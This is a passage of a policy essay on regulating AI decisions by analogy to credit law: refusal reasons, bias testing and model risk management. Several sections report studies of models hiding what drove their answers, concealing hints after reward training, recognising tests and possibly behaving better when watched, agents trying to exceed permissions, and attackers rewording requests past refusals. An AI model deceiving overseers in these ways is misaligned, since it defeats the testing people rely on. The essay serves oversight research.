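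More access alone wouldn't make a developer act on an auditor's findings, as Upstart's monitor discovered. Illinois can at least take a developer to court for breaking the state's audit law. But if a safety problem doesn't violate any commitment in the developer's framework, an auditor in Illinois may be able to do little more than write a critical report.

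## Can a general-purpose model give reasons that a person can rely on?

A lender that uses a language model to decide applications must still give the principal reasons for a refusal, because Regulation B applies whatever method the lender uses. Federal law has no general equivalent for people refused jobs or flats, so Congress or the states would have to create one. A language model passes an application through billions of weights instead of adding up separate points, and it will write a fluent reason for its decision if someone asks for one.

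### One loan file, three reasons

A "reason" for a model's decision can mean the explanation the model writes, the facts that would change the decision if they were different, or the criteria the lender told the model to apply, and these can all differ.

Suppose a lender's written policy allows debt payments of up to 45 percent of income and requires at least 24 months in the current job. The lender gives a language model this policy with each application. One applicant has a debt ratio of 43 percent, has been in her job for 14 months, and has written a covering note in informal English. The model recommends refusing her because her debts are too high for her income.

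Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same file can lead to different decisions. An analyst runs this file 100 times, and the model refuses it 80 times. She then tests each fact in two ways, again with 100 runs for each version. First she improves that fact and leaves the rest of the file alone. Then she improves everything else and leaves that fact as it was. The figures are invented:

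| Fact | Refusals if only this fact improves | Refusals if everything else improves |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio of 43 percent | 74 | 10 |
| 14 months in the job | 45 | 40 |
| Informal note | 30 | 15 |

The model's text gives her debts as the reason for the refusal, but they are within the lender's limit and make little difference in either test. Under the lender's policy, the reason would be her short time in the job. In the first test, the note matters most, since rewriting it prevents 50 of the 80 refusals. In the second, her short time in the job comes closest to producing a refusal by itself.

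Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model behaved. The two tests are versions of measures called comprehensiveness and sufficiency. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that such measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. They argue that neither measure is correct in general, because an explanation may claim that a fact was necessary for the result or that it was enough to produce it. For refusal letters, they favour comparing the applicant with someone close to the standard for approval.

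The official commentary on Regulation B requires reasons that "accurately describe" the factors the lender considered, so the letter can't cite the debt ratio here. The lender can't just quote its policy either, because the policy describes what the lender wanted the model to do, not what it did. An accurate letter would probably give both the short time in the job and the note's informal English. The lender won't want to admit the second reason, but informal English might be a proxy for national origin, and one purpose of the letter is to expose that kind of problem.

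Chance also affected the decision, since the model would have approved the same file in one run out of five. A lender could reduce the effect of chance by running every application many times and using the majority result.

Real models show milder versions of this disagreement. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 2,500 synthetic loan applications in pairs that differed in one respect. In one pair, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. In its reasoning, the same debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable concern in one case and was outweighed by other strengths in the other. Across all the applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision flipped, its reasoning cited religion only 12.4 percent of the time. Two smaller models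 favoured formally written applications by three to four percentage points, and their reasoning usually didn't cite the writing style either.

These effects are much smaller than in the invented file, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. But a lender that read only the models' reasoning would have missed most of the effects.

### Does written reasoning show what drove the answer?

Many models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether those steps reveal what influenced the answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint, such as a suggestion from the user or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its use of the hint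 appeared in its chain of thought.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that when models used a hint to reach an answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so a detailed explanation isn't a sign of a faithful one. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned the hints less than 2 percent of the time.

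Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions. The rates ranged from 39.7 percent to 89.9 percent, and model family and training method predicted them better than size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. The search is a crude measure, but the gap matters because a refused applicant would normally see only the final answer. The rates also depend on how the responses are classified, with three methods giving results up to 12.9 points apart on the same responses.

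Some researchers think these tests are too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is a reasonable defence of treating a chain of thought as a partial record of how a model worked, but it doesn't help a lender much, because a refusal letter can't leave out a principal reason.

Other tests remove steps from the reasoning to see whether the answer depends on them. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) did this with 16 leading models. In most general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and a version of Claude Opus, removing a step changed the answer less than 18 percent of the time. OpenAI trained o4-mini specifically to reason, and its answers depended on a step 74 to 88 percent of the time on five of six tasks. An unnecessary step may still be true, because a model may be able to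 answer an easy question without it. But it's weak evidence of why the model gave that answer.

A model can also mention a factor that hardly affects its decision. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tested four models on simulated decisions about whether to deploy a system. When the researchers raised a probability in the scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the increase in at least 92 percent of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30 percent of cases. Some other factors changed the models' decisions substantially without appearing in their explanations.

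Anthropic reported better results on a related question, describing Claude Opus 4.8's written reasoning as a good reflection of what the model went on to do. That is useful for predicting an agent's next action, but a credit applicant needs to know which facts in her file led to the refusal. The written reasoning could correctly indicate that the model will refuse her and still give the wrong reason.

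Larger models seem to describe their own decisions more accurately. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit a text so that their own answer would change, and the larger ones succeeded more often. However, some prompts made the explanations more convincing but less faithful. A lender can reasonably use a model's stated reasons as hypotheses, but it shouldn't copy them into a letter without testing them.

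### When the model only writes the letter

A lender could keep its conventional credit model and use a language model only to put that model's reasons into plain English. The language model would then have to reproduce a list of reasons correctly, but it wouldn't have to explain its own output.

A small language model can misstate reasons even when it is given them. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a credit model and gave its four main factors for each applicant to a language model, along with whether each factor raised or lowered the risk. The language model had 2.7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. In one case they audited, its explanation reversed the direction of three of the four factors. An applicant who received that explanation might have tried to change things that were already helping her.

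Larger models do better. Geng, Liu and colleagues, in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, found that GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably reproduced the rankings of factors they were given. In an example from *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained that an applicant had asked for a 48-month loan when approved applicants averaged about 18 months, and that his credit history had counted in his favour. Every value, direction and ranking in the explanation matched the data. The explanation was also more informative than "length of loan", a reason that might satisfy Regulation B.

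The letter can only be as accurate as the list of factors it is based on. Pratama and Tseng explained their credit model with two common tools, whose top-ten lists had eight factors in common but in a different order. They recommend checking each text after the language model writes it, instead of relying on careful instructions to the model. A computer can do most of this cheaply by comparing the factors in the text, and the direction of each one's effect, with the original list.

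An accurate reason can still be bad advice. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) shows this with rules for public housing, food assistance, student aid and computer access. In one case, a family had assets above the $100,000 limit for public housing and also owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to exclude them. A language model correctly gave their assets as a reason for the refusal, but if they had reduced their assets and reapplied, they would have been refused again because of the home.

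When several rules each block an application, an explanation can lead to approval only if it names at least one changeable fact from each rule. Arunkumar V tested 141,750 explanations from 20 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The five leading commercial models met this standard in 92 to 99 percent of refusals with multiple reasons, but averaged 84 percent where at least four independent rules applied. Asking for every applicable rule helped the weaker models considerably.

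Even this standard is lenient, because it is met if any change to the named facts would lead to approval. In a test of 13 mostly small models, following the advice exactly as written led to approval in only 8 to 56 percent of cases.

The study also suggests that examiners could audit refusal letters better by asking whether acting on the stated reasons would get the applicant approved. Arunkumar V had other language models judge the explanations. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the judges passed 84 to 89 percent of explanations and could barely distinguish useful ones from useless ones. When asked whether acting on the explanation would get the request approved, the best judge ranked a useful explanation above a useless one 97 percent of the time.

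### Ways to make the reasons checkable

The most direct method is to run the file again with one fact changed, as the analyst did above. This can show that the fact affected the decision, regardless of what the model wrote. But testing 20 facts for a single refusal, with 100 runs of the original file and 100 of each changed version, would take 2,100 runs. At an invented price of half a cent per run, that would cost about $10. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, needed about 440 runs per file to estimate Shapley values for 21 facts, partly because they asked for a probability rather than a yes or no.

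A lender could save money by asking the model which change would reverse its decision and testing that change first. The lender would also need a rule for how large an effect must be to count as a cause. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) treated a claimed cause as real if changing it moved the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the rate moved by 15 or less. By that rule, the note in the loan file just qualifies as a cause, the debt ratio does not, and time in the job, at 35 points, falls between the two thresholds.

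Repeated runs also miss any influence that nobody thinks to test, and an edit to a file can change more than the analyst intended. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42 percent of their candidate factors because the altered files didn't allow a clean comparison.

A safer design limits the language model to extracting facts. For example, the model might read an applicant's bank statements and record a monthly income of $4,000 and a job that began 14 months ago. The lender then uses an ordinary scorecard to make the decision, and can work out the principal reasons by arithmetic. Young describes a similar approach in research on reasoning, where a model translates a question into computer code and a separate program solves it. People can then inspect the calculation, although the translation may still be wrong.

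The lender should therefore show the applicant the extracted facts. If the letter lists her income as $2,900 because the model missed a second employer, she can spot the mistake. The model should extract only verifiable facts, such as a date or an amount. If it extracts "job stability: low", it is still making an unexplained judgement, just at an earlier stage.

With this design, the lender loses whatever a language model could learn from the rest of the file, such as a letter explaining that an old debt followed a divorce. For ordinary credit data, the loss may be small. AlMarri and colleagues compared three small language models with a conventional boosted-tree model on LendingClub loans. The conventional model ranked a repaid loan above a defaulted one 73 percent of the time, against 67 percent for the best language model, and combining the two did no better than the conventional model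 alone. A current frontier model might close the gap, but a lender should have to show that it does before accepting decisions that are harder to explain.

Lenders should also save the documents, the instructions, the exact model version, its settings and its output for each decision. A sample specification from arc42, a project that publishes templates for software documentation, requires every reason to trace back to data recorded at the time and sends any application that fails this test to a person. These records show what went into the model and what came out. They don't explain the result, but nobody can investigate it later without them. They also create a large store of sensitive information, and they become much less useful if the supplier retires the model version that made the decision.

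Finally, a regulator could bar models from decisions their users can't explain. The CFPB's withdrawn 2022 circular did roughly this for credit. Under a ban, officials wouldn't have to determine why a model behaved as it did, because the lender would have to prove that its method works or use another one. Those harmed would include applicants whom a scorecard would refuse but a more flexible model would accept. A ban makes most sense where a fact-extracting design is available and a wrong refusal is serious, as it is for a mortgage, and less sense for choosing which customers receive a leaflet.

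### Who would owe the notice?

The duty to send the letter should stay with the deployer, as it does for a lender that buys a scorecard, because the deployer has the applicant's file and chose to rely on the model. The developer knows how it trained the model and can examine its internal workings, but it may never learn about the applicant.

But a deployer can't explain a model's decisions if it can't examine how the model makes them. *Adverse Action Notice Compliance Considerations for Creditors That Use AI* (Dankworth, Gesser and colleagues, 2023) advises lenders that they must understand where their information comes from and how they assess it. A lender that can access a model only over the internet can rerun it but can't inspect its internals. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) traces how concepts develop across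 a model's internal layers and uses the pattern to detect unfaithful reasoning. For a closed model, only the developer or someone it gave access to could do this.

Regulators could therefore require the developer to support the deployer. The developer might have to keep model versions available for as long as applicants can complain, warn deployers before changing a model, allow large numbers of test runs, and help investigate disputed decisions. It wouldn't have to write to the applicant. If a developer refused these terms, the deployer would have to choose a different model or use this one only to extract facts.

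A deployer might try to avoid all this by calling the model's output a recommendation. Under Regulation B, if a loan officer makes the decision, the letter must give the officer's reasons. An officer who accepts 99 percent of recommendations after a few seconds probably has no reasons of her own. In such cases, a regulator could treat the recommendation as the decision, much as the EU's top court did with credit scores that lenders draw strongly on.

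### Harms with no refused applicant

If hackers used a frontier model to help shut down a town's water plant, even a perfectly faithful letter of reasons would be no use to the residents, because nobody would have made a decision about them.

The best reply is that the developer decided to release the model and can publish its reasons for doing so. Like a refusal letter, published reasons commit their author to an account that others can challenge. Incident reports, which several frontier AI laws require, can then show whether events contradicted that account.

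Readers can already scrutinize, to some extent, the reasons developers publish for releasing a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model was no more capable overall than the company's earlier Fable 5. Anthropic had judged that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions), and it found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. This argument depends on the assessment of Fable 5, so a reader looking for a weakness can start there.

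When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, it changed its description of how capable a model must be to cross a threshold for biological weapons. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic called this a clarification in the system card but a revision in its safety policy. He argued that the new threshold was harder to reach and therefore weakened the policy. Anthropic may have had good grounds for the change, but Mowshowitz could compare the two descriptions only because the company had published both.

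Still, a critic has fewer rights than a borrower who is refused credit. The critic can't demand the underlying records or formally dispute an error, and the developer doesn't have to respond. Incident reports go mainly to officials, and some arrive only after people have been hurt.

Published reasons are also harder to test. An analyst can rerun a loan file with a different income, but nobody can change one test result and rerun a company's decision to release a model. To check whether the published reasons were the real ones, someone would have to read the internal test results and the messages between the managers who decided, as investigators did at the student lender Earnest.

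## Can a general-purpose model be tested for unequal outcomes?

An analyst tests a scorecard for discrimination by comparing how it made one kind of decision for different groups in one pool of applicants. A general-purpose model has no single pool of applicants, and many of its uses don't involve approving or refusing anyone. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026) tested GPT-4o's ratings of how well advertisements matched people's searches. In one case with an especially large gap, the model rated a personal loan advertisement "good" in all ten runs when the search mentioned men and "fair" in all ten when it mentioned women. A search engine that relied on these ratings might show the offer to fewer women, even though the model made no lending decision.

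Test results also depend on the instructions given to the model. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) asked models to set mortgage rates for applicants who differed only in their stated race. The gaps in rates were generally smaller when the prompt gave more details of the loan. The developer may also replace the model with a new version that behaves differently. A test result therefore applies to one version, with one set of instructions and one pool of applicants.

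### Two kinds of test

In a paired test, the analyst gives the model two files that are identical except for a sign of group membership, such as a name or a stated race. If the decisions differ by more than chance would explain, the sign must have caused the difference. Economists have long tested employers this way by sending them fictitious résumés.

In an outcome test, an analyst takes one deployer's real decisions and compares approval rates between groups, for example with the adverse impact ratio. Outcome tests and paired tests can't replace each other, because outcome tests are used to detect disparate impact and paired tests to detect disparate treatment.

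### What paired tests have found

Anthropic ran a broad paired test on its own model, Claude 2.0, in 2023. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to write 70 scenarios that each called for a yes-or-no decision, from approving a mortgage to granting parole. The researchers varied the person's age, race and gender to produce 9,450 prompts. Claude tended to favour women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and to disfavour people over 60. The racial gaps were much smaller when only a name suggested the person's race.

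Research on mortgages found the opposite racial gap. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, took 1,000 real applications from 2022 and gave GPT-4 Turbo six versions of each, one for every combination of two races and three credit scores. They repeated the experiment with names or cities in place of a stated race, and with an added instruction to "use no bias".

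| What the model saw | Approval of Black applicants | Interest rate for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 8.5 points lower | 0.35 points higher |
| Name only | 1.3 points lower | 0.10 points higher |
| City with the state's largest Black share, compared with the smallest | No significant gap | 0.06 points higher |
| Stated race and "use no bias" | No significant gap | 0.14 points higher |

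In the first row, being Black reduced an applicant's chance of approval by as much as losing about 120 points of credit score. Bowen and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and all of them set higher interest rates for Black applicants. Claude 3 Opus also answered nearly all of the requests about white applicants but only 74 percent of those about Black applicants, even after up to ten attempts. An analyst who discarded the unanswered requests would have missed this difference.

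Developers have since replaced all of these models, and newer ones give different results. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of résumés each. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, advanced only the candidate with a typically white name in 953 pairs, and only the one with a typically Black name in 443. It treated the two alike in all the others, so the gap was:

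(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 ≈ 2.1 percentage points

Every later model had either no significant gap or one that favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points. OpenAI's models first favoured white names by 2.1 points, then favoured Black names by 0.6 points, and then showed almost no gap in GPT-5.4-mini. A regulator relying on a test of an older version could get even the direction of the bias wrong.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on lending as well as hiring and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests, changing only the applicants' names. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. The effect of a candidate's position in the list was at least as large as any demographic effect they measured.

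Vohra and Ravikiran also asked the models what an obvious paired comparison was for, and 89 percent of the time the models identified it as a test of fairness or bias. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it does in ordinary use, so the researchers disguised some comparisons by mixing applicants of different quality. The models then volunteered that explanation only 2 percent of the time, and there was still no significant gap. The disguised test was precise enough in hiring, but not in lending, to rule out a penalty as large as the one reported in an earlier study.

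Recent models therefore seem to treat people with different names about equally, which is progress. But a name is a weak signal, and in the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, models from 2025 or earlier responded to a sentence about the applicant's religion.

Age is also a persistent problem. Claude 2.0 disfavoured older people, and GPT-4 Turbo approved 70-year-olds 1.6 percentage points less often than 30-year-olds. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten open models before and after post-training, when developers teach a raw model to follow instructions and give better answers. Eight of the ten became less favourable to older job applicants. The two other 2026 experiments didn't vary age, so their clean results don't rule out age bias.

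### Passing one test and failing the other

The invented lender described earlier treats applicants with similar debts alike, whatever their race. If an analyst swaps the names on its files, no decision changes, so the paired test shows no gap. An outcome test still shows a large gap, because more of the Black applicants have high debts and debt therefore acts as a proxy for race.

Bowen and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave GPT-4 Turbo the files of 1,000 real, approved mortgages, with true credit scores and no mention of race. The model set rates 0.30 percentage points higher for Black borrowers on average. When the researchers accounted for credit scores and other risk factors, the gap fell to a statistically insignificant 0.055 points. According to *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, older automated government underwriting systems that don't consider race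 are also less likely to approve minority applicants, and observable risk factors explain most of the racial gap in lenders' refusals.

An outcome test can't determine whether such a gap is justified, and whether the lender has to justify it depends on which law applies.

Stand-ins for race are harder to find in a language model than in a scorecard. An analyst can examine a scorecard's dozen characteristics one by one, but a language model might also read a covering letter that suggests the applicant's background through her phrasing, her employer or the name of her church. The model may also hold information about race that doesn't affect its decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave a model 1,500 pairs of mortgage files that differed only in the applicant's name. Its decisions showed no racial gap, but its internal calculations still distinguished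 the two groups. A model that shows no gap under one set of instructions might therefore still use race under different instructions.

Outcome tests have blind spots too. If one group's applicants have stronger files on average and the model marks them down, approval rates may still be equal. Combining results from several deployers can also hide a gap. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) examines about 4 million real applications screened by pymetrics, which assesses job candidates through online games. The company's models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants overall, a ratio of 0.90, well above the four-fifths benchmark.

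Because employers hire for particular jobs, the researchers also tested each position separately. About 11 percent of the positions with enough data had a significant gap that failed the benchmark for Black applicants, and those positions received 26 percent of Black applicants' applications. Pymetrics had tried to remove such gaps from every model it built. These were not language models, but averaging is a bigger concern for language models, because a developer that reported one figure for all its customers could be combining results from a lender in Ohio and a recruiter in London.

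### What would a fairer alternative be?

The less discriminatory alternative to a scorecard is another scorecard, but a lender that uses a language model can change the instructions, the model, or the part of the work that it gives to the model.

Changing the model's instructions is the easiest fix. Tamkin and colleagues told Claude 2.0 that it was illegal to consider protected characteristics, or that it should ignore them. This cut the characteristics' average effect to one that would move a person's chance of a favourable decision from 50 to about 54 percent, and the new decisions still correlated closely with the old ones. The wording matters. In the mortgage experiment, "use no bias" removed the whole approval gap and about 60 percent of the rate gap, while a reminder to obey fair-lending law removed only about 70 percent of the approval gap and 30 percent of the rate gap.

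These instructions tell the model to disregard the applicant's group. They are unlikely to close a gap that comes from credit scores, because in that case the model isn't relying on race. The lender would have to change what the model considers, for instance by asking it to count on-time rent payments. The lender could test many versions of the instructions on past applications. At an invented price of half a cent per run, testing 50 versions on 2,000 applications would cost $500. As with scorecards, the lender should then check the best version on applications that weren't used in the tests.

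It also has to check that the model predicts repayment as well with the new instructions as with the old ones. Neither experiment could show this, because Anthropic's invented decisions had no right answers and the mortgage applicants' credit scores were made up.

Changing the model can help too, but a more advanced model isn't necessarily fairer. Claude 3 Opus recommended approval for Black applicants at a rate 9.8 percentage points lower than for otherwise identical white applicants. That gap was much larger than the one for Claude 3 Sonnet, a smaller model from the same family.

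The third choice is to have the language model extract facts and let a scorecard decide. The lender can then search for a fairer scorecard by the usual methods. The lender should also test the extraction, which is easier to check than a judgement because there is a right answer. If the model misses second jobs more often in one group's bank statements, the lender can find the error by comparing a sample of the extracted facts with the statements.

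Giving close cases to loan officers is a less dependable remedy. Tamkin and colleagues warned that people tend to defer to automated advice, so human review isn't a sufficient safeguard. Close cases are also where bank examiners look for discrimination.

### Who can run each test?

The deployer sees what happens to applicants but has to rely on the developer to retrain the model, and the developer seldom sees those outcomes.

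| | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Paired test | On any task, before release | With its own instructions and files |
| Outcome test | Only if deployers share their decisions | If it knows or can estimate applicants' groups |
| Check against later results | Seldom has the data | Only for the people it accepted |
| Remedies | Retrain the model or alter its internal workings | Change the instructions, model, cut-off or role of staff |

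A sensible way to divide the testing would be for the developer to run paired tests on common decisions for every new version and publish the prompts with the results. Deployers could then reuse the prompts but couldn't treat the results as clearance for their own systems. A lender would still have to test its own instructions on its own applicants, just as it remains responsible for a scorecard it buys. For loans other than mortgages, it would usually have to estimate applicants' race with BISG, which introduces errors.

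The lender doesn't have to start again with each new version of the model. It can run last year's applications through the new version and compare approval rates within a day, before any real applicant is affected. Only the comparison with repayment takes years.

If the lender finds a gap that new instructions can't fix, it needs a way to get the developer's attention. A large bank might manage this through its contract, but a credit union with 30 employees probably couldn't. A regulator could collect complaints from deployers and require the developer to investigate when several report the same problem.

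### Refused everywhere

Someone refused by one lender can usually try another. If five lenders each refuse 40 percent of applicants, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all five refuse the same person is:

0.4⁵ ≈ 1 percent

If five lenders use the same model with the same instructions and cut-off, and it rejects 40 percent of applicants, an applicant has a 40 percent chance of being rejected by all five. Researchers call this reliance on one system "algorithmic monoculture". *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) set out the hypothesis that systems built from shared components will increasingly reject the same people.

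In the pymetrics data, 4 percent of people who applied for ten positions were rejected for all ten, more than chance would produce. Bommasani and colleagues then ran a sample of applicants through hundreds of the company's models. They estimated that an applicant choosing among plausible jobs would need 25 applications to reduce her risk of total rejection below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. By contrast, they found that rejections followed the pattern expected from independent decisions in an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large employers.

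Using language models from different companies may not help much. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, so the problem could grow as models improve.

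The researchers then simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' decisions had been independent, that share would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent.

Bone and colleagues traced much of this agreement to post-training. They counted an applicant as shut out if at least nine of their ten models usually preferred a rival. Post-training raised the share of applicants shut out from 5.6 to 17.3 percent, mainly because the models came to agree about skills and experience. Age bias then affected who was shut out, with 20.1 percent of older applicants shut out compared with 14.5 percent of younger ones.

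Some philosophers and economists doubt that this is as bad as it sounds. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that several common objections fail and that the rest aren't decisive. Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which each firm had one job to fill, and found that when the firms shared a single model, the people who were hired got jobs they liked better, because the strongest candidates had several offers to choose from.

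That defence is weaker for credit. When one candidate doesn't get a job, someone else does, but lenders don't have a fixed number of loans to give, so a good borrower whom every lender refuses may go without. Refusals based on a shared model may protect people who can't repay from debt, but if the model misjudges someone, no other lender's assessment will correct the mistake. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) recounts Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's argument that exclusion on this scale is unfair even when overall accuracy is high.

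No lender can detect the problem from its own records, because each sees only its own refusals. Bone and colleagues want central regulators to run standard tests that compare firms. Without knowing which models the lenders used, a financial regulator could send the same 1,000 fictitious files to many lenders' systems and count how many files every lender refused.

### Judging safety by results

An outcome test measures the results of a lender's decisions, regardless of what the lender intended. Officials could judge a model's safety in the same way. For example, a tester can count how often a model helps with cyberattacks, even if its developer intended it to refuse.

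Paired tests could also be useful in safety testing. A tester could make the same dangerous request twice, once in an obvious test and once in what looks like ordinary work. If the model refused only in the obvious test, its good results in other tests would be much weaker evidence that it is safe. Safety testers have good reason to try this because models so readily recognised the fairness tests.

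A discrimination test uses one group's approval rate as the standard for another's. A test of whether a model helps attackers has no comparison group, so someone has to decide what failure rate is acceptable. Lenders also make thousands of similar decisions, which gives analysts many cases to compare, whereas a frontier model's worst failures may be too rare to have a measurable rate.

Averages are also less informative when someone is trying to cause the failure. A model that refuses 99.9 percent of 10,000 dangerous requests still answers ten of them. Unlike a typical loan applicant, an attacker can try many times in quick succession, rewording a request until one version works.

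Finally, the reason for a good result matters more in safety testing than in credit audits. Applicants benefit from equal approval rates whatever the lender's motives, but a model's refusal of a dangerous request doesn't protect the public if the model refused only because it recognised a test.

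## Can a frontier developer manage its models as a bank does?

Banks use model risk management to find out whether a model works and where it stops working. A developer worried about cyberattacks has the same questions and could adopt the practice without waiting for a law. It doesn't depend on a refused applicant or on a comparison between groups. Some parts would transfer easily, but others work only because a credit scorecard does one job and fails often enough for a bank to measure its failures.

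### Purpose, inventory and design

A bank can state a scorecard's purpose in one sentence, and the validator judges everything else about the scorecard against that purpose. A frontier developer can't write an equivalent sentence for a model that it sells to programmers, hospitals and schools. Developers do publish rules against certain uses, and they name the dangers they test for in their safety frameworks. They could also write a statement for each major use they promote, such as operating a web browser, with evidence that the model is fit for it. Customers will still find uses that nobody listed, so the statements could never cover every use.

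The inventory is much easier to copy. The Federal Reserve notes that banks commonly list models under development as well as those in use. A developer's list would have to include unreleased models that its staff use, test versions without the usual refusals, and the smaller models that filter requests. A thief could do more harm with one of the test versions than with the public product. Yet according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), external checks still largely leave out the risks of using models internally before release.

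The inventory should also record which safety arguments depend on earlier ones. Anthropic's case for releasing Claude Opus 5 relied partly on its assessment of Fable 5. If someone found a mistake in the older assessment, the inventory would show which later releases to re-examine.

Conceptual soundness is harder to assess. A validator can find out why a scorecard takes 22 points off an applicant. In a 2025 essay for the Systemic Risk Centre, Michael Hsu, who ran the OCC until February 2025, compared conventional models to mechanical watches with interlocking gears. A language model works more like neurons firing, and people can interpret little of it.

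A developer can still have someone review the reasoning behind its safety claims. If it concludes that a model can't help with a biological weapon because the model failed a 50-question exam, a reviewer would ask whether the exam covered the steps where a real attacker would get stuck, whether the model had the right tools and enough attempts, and whether a retrained copy would do better. The reviewer would be checking the developer's argument about the model, with no equivalent of a bank's check on each weight in a credit scorecard.

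### A thousand defaults or none

Outcomes analysis, in which a bank compares its estimates with what borrowers later did, is the hardest part to transfer. A lender with 20,000 loans and a 5 percent default rate has 1,000 defaults to learn from. If borrowers default independently, the standard deviation is:

√(20,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 31

Chance will therefore rarely move the number of defaults by more than about 60, so the lender knows its default rate to within 0.3 percentage points. The lender also has enough defaults to check each range of scores separately.

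A frontier developer hopes to have no disasters to count. Say it wants to show that its agent wipes a customer's database on fewer than one task in a million. It runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

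When p is small, the logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p, so:

n × p ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and therefore p ≈ 3/n

A thousand trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3 percent. To show that it is below one in a million, the developer needs about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 4.7 million in total.

At an invented price of half a cent each, three million short exchanges would cost $15,000. But an agent may work on a task for hours, and at an invented $2 per task the bill would be $6 million. The developer would then have to start again with its next model, and Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major releases at roughly 110 days. Even a target of one in a million isn't strict, because if customers gave the agent ten million tasks a day, that rate would mean ten wiped databases a day.

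The trials also have to resemble real use, which is a bigger obstacle than the cost. A developer might write 1,000 scenarios and run each 3,000 times. If the result depends mostly on the scenario, this is closer to 1,000 independent trials than to three million, and the upper bound goes back to 0.3 percent. Recent models also often suspect they are being tested, according to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

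A developer doesn't have to count rare failures if it can show that its model is incapable of the harm. If a model can't complete the difficult steps of making a weapon even with an expert's help, how reliably it refuses matters little. Gomez and colleagues explain that this argument justified much of the early focus on testing models, but it weakens as capabilities grow. Recent models have already crossed developers' own thresholds for chemical and biological dangers.

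The developer could instead test its safeguards separately. If one dangerous request in 1,000 gets past the model's refusals, and a monitor misses one in 1,000 of those, one in a million gets past both. About 3,000 trials without a failure could support each figure. But the developer has to test the monitor on requests that have already got past the refusals, because a disguise that gets a request past one language model may well get it past another. If the monitor misses one in ten of those requests, one dangerous request in 10,000 gets past both.

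Near misses provide some evidence too, much as early missed payments do for a bank. A developer can count how often an agent tries to exceed its permissions and a control stops it. If the count doubles after an update, something has probably gone wrong. A bank knows from experience how many early missed payments become defaults, but a developer has no comparable record connecting near misses to disasters.

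### Monitoring and limits on use

Developers can monitor their models faster than lenders can, because they see how people use a model within seconds, while a lender waits two years for its results. This makes common problems, such as invented facts or broken code, fairly easy to track. But some serious harms happen where the developer can't see them. A developer may have a record of a program its model wrote but never learn that the customer used it to attack a water plant. It also can't monitor stolen copies, or models that people have downloaded and run themselves.

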